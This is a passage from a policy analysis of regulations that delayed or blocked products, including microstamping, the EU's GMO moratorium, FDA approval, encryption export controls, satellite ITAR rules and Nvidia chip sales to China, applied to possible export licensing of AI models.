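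In 2018 California's supreme court held that judges could not strike down the law just because nobody could comply with it. In *Pena v. Lindley* (McKeown, 2018), a federal appeals court also upheld the rule, partly because buyers could still choose other handguns. A federal judge first blocked the requirements in 2023, finding that they probably violated the constitutional right to bear arms. An appeals court later reinstated the requirements for the two accident-prevention features but left the microstamping requirement blocked. New pistols are now reaching the roster for the first time in over a decade, according to *New Handguns Added to California Roster Pursuant to Boland v. Bonta*, a notice from the gun-rights group CRPA.

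The rule was meant to help police trace cartridge cases, but nobody sold a microstamping pistol, so police never had a marked case to trace. Legislators had hoped the requirement would lead manufacturers to develop the technology, and manufacturers might have done so if they had seen a profit in it. But each would have had to redesign its guns for one state, and an exemption let it keep selling its older models there, so it had little reason to invest.

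California has since reversed the order of the steps. The state must now investigate whether microstamping works, write performance standards and check whether manufacturers can buy the parts before it can require their use, according to the California Department of Justice's *Senate Bill (SB) 452 Microstamping*. The requirement can begin in 2028 at the earliest.

### Crops that waited for an answer

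The European Union stopped approving genetically modified crops in October 1998, though no law required it to and it had a working procedure under which it had already approved several. Five member states had said they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing modified ingredients, and the European Commission stopped pushing applications through over their objections. Howse and Horn (2009), in *European Communities*, described the pause as a political decision to wait for a more rigorous system.

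The applicants had received no refusal, so they had nothing to appeal and no fault to correct. They also could not bring a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO), because only governments can. The United States, Canada and Argentina did so in 2003.

The European Commission denied that a moratorium existed and pointed to more than 30 genetically modified food and feed products it had approved, according to CORDIS's *WTO panel rules EU moratorium on GMOs was illegal*. The WTO panel looked at the applications still pending and concluded in September 2006 that a general de facto moratorium had been in effect from June 1999 to August 2003. In the summary by InforMEA, an environmental law database, the moratorium was general because it affected every pending application and de facto because no body had formally adopted it. The panel also examined 27 individual products and found undue delay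 for 24 of them, according to *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a page from USTR, the American trade office that helped bring the case.

The panel faulted officials for delaying without a good reason for each delay. It rejected most of the complainants' other claims and did not decide whether the crops were safe or whether the EU could insist on assessing them first. The Oakland Institute, an advocacy group, adds in its *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations* that a moratorium may still be lawful in some circumstances.

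The ruling also came after the EU had resumed approvals in 2004, so the panel recommended no action on the general moratorium. A company that had applied in 1998 had lost five years of sales and received no compensation.

The pause was supposed to protect health and the environment while the EU wrote better rules. It gave the EU time to adopt its labelling and tracing laws in 2003. Whether it prevented any harm is unknown, because nobody has shown that the delayed crops would have caused any. Approval did not bring the goods back. Four years after the ruling, Lieberman and Zito found in *Contested Frames* that modified foods were still hard to find in European shops. Many shoppers distrusted them and retailers had little reason to stock them, so low demand caused part of what looked like the rule's effect.

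### A tax that few people were meant to pay

The Marihuana Tax Act of 1937 taxed cannabis in the United States but did not forbid anyone to buy or sell it. Doctors, growers and dealers had to register and pay between $1 and $24 a year, according to *1937 $1 Marihuana Tax Stamp, yellow green*, a Mystic Stamp Company page for stamp collectors. Each transfer required an official order form and a tax of $1 an ounce if the buyer had registered, or $100 an ounce if not. The $100 tax, equivalent to more than $2,000 today, was far above the price of an ounce.

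The Senate Finance Committee reported in 1937 that the tax was meant to raise revenue and to prevent transfers to people who would use the drug for "undesirable purposes". It added that unregistered buyers would ordinarily be illicit users. The Act imposed a modest licence on pharmacists and in effect prohibited the drug for everyone else. In the applicant's calculation, Congress had set *C* far above *V* for the people it wanted to exclude. The Supreme Court upheld the tax in 1950, although it recognised that Congress wanted to restrict the trade as well as raise money.

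For an unregistered buyer who was willing to pay, paying the tax also meant confessing to a crime in most states, because the order form recorded the buyer's name and those states already punished possession. In 1969 the Supreme Court ruled for Timothy Leary, a former Harvard lecturer, holding that the constitutional protection against self-incrimination made this a complete defence. Congress replaced the Act with an open prohibition the following year.

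The Act was meant to keep cannabis away from recreational users while leaving medicine and industry alone, but, as with e-cigarettes, the rule had its greatest effect on the people most willing to obey it. Medical use declined because of the paperwork and the fear of prosecution, and in 1942 cannabis was removed from the official American list of medicines. Recreational users bought it illegally, and by the 1960s there were far more of them.

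### Drug review, strict but passable

Under a 1938 American law, a new drug was deemed approved 60 days after a company applied to sell it, unless the FDA objected or extended the period. When a manufacturer applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in 1960, the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept the drug off the market by repeatedly asking for more evidence of safety. Meanwhile, doctors abroad found that thalidomide had caused severe deformities in thousands of babies.

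Congress responded in 1962 with amendments that required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The amendments also ended automatic approval, so a drug could not go on sale until the FDA approved it. The Cato Institute (2024), which favours free markets, argued that the FDA had never rejected thalidomide and might well have approved it even under the new law. Requiring proof of effectiveness would have helped little, since thalidomide did work as a sedative. But ending automatic approval did address the danger Kelsey had faced, that a drug would go on sale because a reviewer ran out of time.

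The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case against the amendments. Companies introduced an average of 42 drugs with new active ingredients each year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Peltzman blamed the cost of compliance for the drop and compared what patients lost with what they saved by not buying useless drugs. He concluded that the losses were much larger, and that the net effect was like a tax of 5% to 10% on all drug purchases. By 1976, developing a new drug cost an estimated $24 million, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, according to *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*.

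The FDA and others replied that researchers had already made the easy discoveries. That explains some of the fall, but new drug introductions fell more sharply in the United States than abroad, even though other countries were also tightening their rules. A better objection is that Peltzman inferred the value of drugs from sales and expert ratings, which reveal little about disasters the rules may have prevented. The FDA also reviewed some 3,400 products it had allowed onto the market before 1962 and judged more than 1,000 of them ineffective. The amendments therefore achieved much of what Congress wanted, though economists still argue about their drawbacks.

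Even on Peltzman's figures, the amendments fell far short of a ban. Sixteen new drugs a year still reached patients, and he compared the damage to a moderate tax. Today the FDA eventually approves roughly nine in ten of the new drugs companies submit. Most weak candidates fail in trials before submission, and companies can discuss with the agency beforehand what evidence it will accept. A company may therefore expect to profit even after spending hundreds of millions of dollars on trials, because a successful drug is worth billions and years of patent protection preserve much of that value during the review.

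The weak point of the FDA's drug approval process was review time, which was about two years for a typical application by the early 1990s. A 1992 law let the agency charge companies a fee for each application and spend the money on more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted target dates for its decisions. Approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, attributed about two thirds of the fall to the law, with most of its effect coming in the first five years. The rest would probably have happened anyway, because approvals were already getting faster.

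The FDA's current review targets are ten months for an ordinary drug and six for an urgent one, according to Friends of Cancer Research's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. If the FDA misses a target, the drug still has to wait. The number of reviewers and the pressure on the agency changed, since Congress renews the fees every five years and reviews the agency's performance. The 180-day deadline for tobacco products is binding law, but it did not produce decisions on time.

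Critics worry that an agency that depends on fees will become too friendly to the companies that pay them, and those companies do help negotiate each renewal. But the fees solved a problem that changing the standard could not have solved. The FDA can also move much faster when the stakes are high enough. In 2020 it authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine for emergency use three weeks after the application, and *Peltzman Revisited* estimated that the net benefits of accelerating vaccine approval that year were unprecedented.

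## Export rules that kept goods off the market

The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 relied on export law, which has often kept products from foreign buyers without banning the products themselves. American companies were free to make strong encryption software, communications satellites and advanced AI chips and sell them at home, but they needed a licence to sell them abroad. For years, many companies could not get one or did not think it worth applying.

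### How a licence can keep goods at home

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular product to a particular foreign buyer. In the United States, the State Department licenses weapons and other items on its Munitions List under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department licenses goods with both civilian and military uses. An exporter finds its product on one of the lists and checks whether the destination requires a licence. If so, it applies with details of the buyer and the intended use.

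Officials can refuse nearly every application even when the law allows exports in principle. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant persuades them to make an exception. The applicant therefore has to put *p*, the chance of approval, close to zero before anyone has read the application.

Officials can also take too long. *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a ruling on encryption by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes rules that usually gave officials 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline. Officials only had to decide appeals "within a reasonable time", and the applicant could not challenge the final decision in court.

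An exporter may not know whether it needs a licence. The same rules exempted encryption code printed on paper but covered identical text on a floppy disk, and officials reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan.

The definition of an export includes deemed exports to foreign nationals inside the United States. For encryption software in the 1990s, it also included posting the software on a website that foreigners could reach, unless the publisher took precautions to keep them out. Websites had no reliable way to do that at the time, so the rule also restricted what Americans could publish for one another.

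### Forty-bit encryption

Until 1996 the State Department treated strong encryption as a munition. The government controlled encryption exports because it wanted to keep reading foreign messages. A department official told the court that the spread of encryption products would make it easier for foreign intelligence targets to hide information vital to national security.

Encryption scrambles a message using a key, which is a secret number. Someone without the key can try every possible one. A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. From 1992, American companies could get quick approval to export software with keys of up to 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion keys.

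In August 1995 the French computer scientist Damien Doligez took eight days to find the 40-bit key protecting a test message from Netscape's web browser, using about 120 workstations and a few more powerful computers. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke another 40-bit test message in three and a half hours. His 250 or so workstations tried about 100 billion keys an hour. The table gives the time these workstations would have needed to try every key of a given length.

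| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 11 hours |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 82 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 4 × 10^23 years |

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000. The machine tested about 90 billion keys a second, so it could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds. The 40-bit export limit let the NSA read foreign messages, but it also let students and well-equipped criminals read them.

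Software companies responded by making two editions of their products. Netscape's American edition used 128-bit keys and its international edition used 40-bit keys. Many Americans ended up with the weaker edition because it was easier to download. IBM's Lotus Notes used 64-bit keys abroad, but each message carried 24 of those bits in a form that only the NSA could read, so the agency had to guess only the other 40.

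Foreign programmers soon supplied the strong encryption that the rules kept American companies from exporting. Fortify, a free program from Australia, turned Netscape's international edition into the full-strength one. In 1997 volunteers took the printed source code of PGP, an American program for encrypting email, to Europe and scanned it back into working software. This was legal because the rules exempted printed material. Two years later, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of which used strong encryption.

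The government relaxed the rules in steps. In December 1996 President Clinton moved control of nonmilitary encryption exports to the Commerce Department. Companies could then export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop a way for officials to recover the keys. The government dropped that condition for 56-bit products at the end of 1998. In January 2000 it allowed companies to sell retail products with keys of any length to most of the world after one technical review. Programmers could post public source code if they told the government where to find it.

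The controls probably delayed strong encryption in the software most people used, which helped the NSA because few people look for a better program. They were much less useful against a determined spy or terrorist, who could download a foreign product. They also left a lasting weakness because programmers never removed the old export-grade encryption. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using it.

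An AI developer could also offer foreigners a weaker version, for example one with stricter filters on questions about hacking. This would work better for a hosted model than it did for Netscape, because the full-strength version would stay on the developer's servers and nobody could write a program like Fortify to unlock it. It would work no better for a published model, since users can remove the safeguards. The comparison with encryption is weaker on the cost of a substitute, because a competent programmer could write strong encryption after reading a published paper, whereas training a frontier model can cost more than $100 million.

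### Code as speech

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein noticed that the export rules controlled encryption software but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short output that nobody can practically reverse. He thought the distinction absurd, and wrote a program called Snuffle to show how to build encryption software from a hash function. Its source code, the version of a program that people write and read, filled fewer than four printed pages. When he asked whether he could publish it, the State Department replied that he needed a licence for the code, for a paper about the method and for instructions in plain English. After he sued, the department said the paper was exempt.

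In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. It held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, and that the government was therefore requiring a licence to speak. American courts rarely accept such a requirement, and the Ninth Circuit rejected this one because officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy, with no firm time limit and no review by a judge.

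The judges called their decision narrow. They did not hold that all software is speech, and they gave no opinion on object code, the version a computer runs. The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, thought exporting encryption code was more like conduct than speech, because most people want the program to work and have no interest in reading it.

The decision did not become settled law. Camp recounted in *Code as Speech* that the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel, but the government then changed the rules. A judge dismissed the case in 2003, after officials said they did not intend to enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein.

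Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, had a similar dispute over code for his course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the Constitution protects source code, but that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. National security can outweigh free speech if the government shows that the harm is real and that the rule would directly reduce it. Because the encryption rules had changed, the court sent the case back without deciding whether they met that test.

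A more recent case concerned computer files for 3D-printing guns. In February 2026 the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* held that purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use is not constitutionally protected speech. The company lost because it had described its files too vaguely for the judges to tell whether they were that kind of code. According to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), the ruling created a five-factor test for deciding which code is protected. In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates something is protected without further evidence that it is expressive.

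None of these cases involved a model's weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an explanation. That makes them more like object code than like Snuffle. A developer could answer that scientists learn from studying published weights. A paper explaining how to train a model would have a much stronger claim to protection as speech. If weights did count as speech, a licensing law would be more likely to survive in court if it had clear criteria, a short deadline and a prompt appeal, all of which the encryption rules lacked.

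### Satellites without American parts

The State Department had long licensed exports of commercial satellites as if they were weapons, but the government moved them to the Commerce Department's more flexible system in 1996. By then, Chinese rockets carrying satellites made by two American companies, Hughes and Loral, had failed. Hoffner explained in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (2020) that the companies allegedly helped a Chinese company find out why. Investigators feared that the advice would also improve China's ballistic missiles, and Hughes and Loral both paid heavy fines.

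Congress ordered satellites back onto the Munitions List in 1998, and the State Department's *Amendments to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1999) put the change into effect the following March. But the violations mainly concerned data about rockets, which the companies' satellite licences had never covered. Closer supervision of launches might have dealt with the problem while harming satellite sales less.

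Under ITAR, one controlled American part brings a whole foreign product under American rules, according to Milbank's *ITAR Reform*. This gave foreign manufacturers a reason to stop buying American parts. In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began marketing an "ITAR-free" satellite, and a Chinese rocket launched the first one in April 2005.

American companies' share of the world market for building satellites fell from 63% in 1996–1998 to 41% in 2002–2005, according to a government study that Hoffner cited. The Space Review, using a different measure, reported a fall from 83% to 50% and attributed a significant part of it to the export rules. It noted that Chinese operators had bought no satellites covered by the American rules since the rules changed, and had bought European ones instead. American space companies surveyed for the government study said licensing problems had cost them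 $2.35 billion in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006.

Hoffner disputed the usual explanation. The industry records a satellite's revenue in its launch year, often three or more years after the order, so some of the early decline came from orders placed before the rules changed. The collapse of the telecommunications boom also bankrupted several American satellite companies. By 2013 the American share had risen to 69%, although satellites were still on the Munitions List. Alcatel's successor, Thales Alenia Space, had by then given up its ITAR-free satellites. American investigators later found that its most profitable model had always contained controlled American parts for which suppliers had failed to get licences.

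These points make it hard to blame the rules for the whole decline, though the rules probably reduced American companies' sales somewhat. The survey figures may be too high, since they came from companies that wanted looser rules. Via Satellite (2000) reported that it might be impossible to tell how much of the loss the controls caused, but that buyers believed American satellites were harder to buy. That belief could have led customers to buy elsewhere even when a licence was available.

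In 2011 the State and Defense departments told Congress that commercial communications satellites could, under certain conditions, come off the Munitions List without threatening national security, according to Via Satellite's *Recovering From ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry*. The change took effect on 10 November 2014 (Office of Space Commerce, *Export Controls*). The reversal was partial, because the ban on sales to China remained and covered even minor American parts in foreign satellites.

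The stricter rules were meant to keep missile technology from China. They made it harder for American engineers to advise Chinese rocket companies, but nobody has established how much they slowed China's military progress. China launched a test satellite for its own navigation system in 2000 and continued to advance.

Satellite makers sell a small number of expensive products to customers they know, so officials can examine each sale. A hosted AI model may have millions of users whose nationality the developer does not know. But the developer can cut off a user who turns out to be dangerous, while a manufacturer cannot take back a satellite in orbit. If every product built on an American model needed American permission, foreign companies would have a reason to build on a Chinese open-weight model instead, just as foreign satellite makers had a reason to build ITAR-free satellites.

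### Chips with two governments in the way

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 to slow Chinese military and AI development. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind the company's best. Under a January 2026 rule, the government reviews export license applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, rather than presuming it will deny them.

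According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the rule let a company ship to China no more than half as many chips as it shipped to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first, and H200s entering the country on their way to China faced a 25% tariff.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License Information for China* (2026) disclosed in November how many chips officials had approved. The table combines these figures with press reports of deliveries.

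| Stage | Chips |
|---|---|
| Requested for China, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| Approved in the same period | 879,000 |
| Delivered by mid-May | None |
| Delivered to ByteDance and Tencent by August | About 20,000 |
| Held in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese permission, November | About 600,000 |

American officials had approved about a quarter of the chips requested, but Chinese restrictions were also an obstacle. China required its own approval for each purchase and wanted most of the chips kept in Hong Kong, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. Running 500,000 of the chips would take about 625 megawatts, more than the combined capacity of Hong Kong's data centres.

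One American condition was that the chips pass through the United States, and this reportedly made Chinese officials worry that the chips might contain hidden vulnerabilities (Engadget, *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026)). An inspection meant to reassure the American government could therefore make China more suspicious of them.

Nvidia did make some sales to China, reporting $2.4 billion from licensed chips in the H200's product family in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That was about 2% of its revenue, whereas China had once provided 13%, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). Nvidia then stopped the shipments without publicly explaining why. In its forecast for the following quarter, Nvidia (2026) assumed no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China.

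The controls have slowed Chinese developers, but they have also given Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Nvidia's share of China's advanced chip market fell from 95% to roughly zero before the H200 deliveries began. Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, cannot yet meet the demand. According to a leaked transcript, which DeepSeek has not confirmed, the Chinese developer's founder wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and received 16,000 (Tom's Hardware, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). DeepSeek had also tried to train a model on Huawei chips, failed repeatedly and gone back to Nvidia's. Chinese companies increasingly use domestic chips to run finished models, which is easier than training them.

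Chinese developers could also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting them in data centres outside China. The Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November to address this, according to Lau and colleagues. A bill that Congress may attach to the annual defence act would go further and permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving Chinese customers remote access to them.

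Officials can count and inspect chips, and smugglers have to move them physically, but anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost. Hosted models are more like rented chips, since the customer uses something that stays on another company's premises.

### Access to a server and possession of a copy

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The rule exempted published weights, which foreigners could already download. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule because it would have "stifled American innovation", as Just Security noted.

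Officials can impose an export restriction on a hosted model at any time and lift it later, as they did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. For an open-weight model, the restriction has to come before publication. Even if a developer offered the weights only to Americans whose identity it had checked, one of them could pass on a copy. In practice, a developer would therefore need an export licence to publish the weights at all, as Bernstein did for his code.

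Foreign users could also replace American open-weight and hosted models at different speeds. If the United States kept its own open-weight models from foreign users, AISI's estimates suggest that Chinese ones might match them within four to seven months. Customers of a hosted model can switch much sooner if they accept a somewhat weaker one. A satellite operator that wanted to avoid American rules had to order a new satellite and wait years for its launch, but a software company may be able to move its product to a Chinese open-weight model within days. A developer could therefore lose customers permanently even if its hosted model were suspended only briefly.
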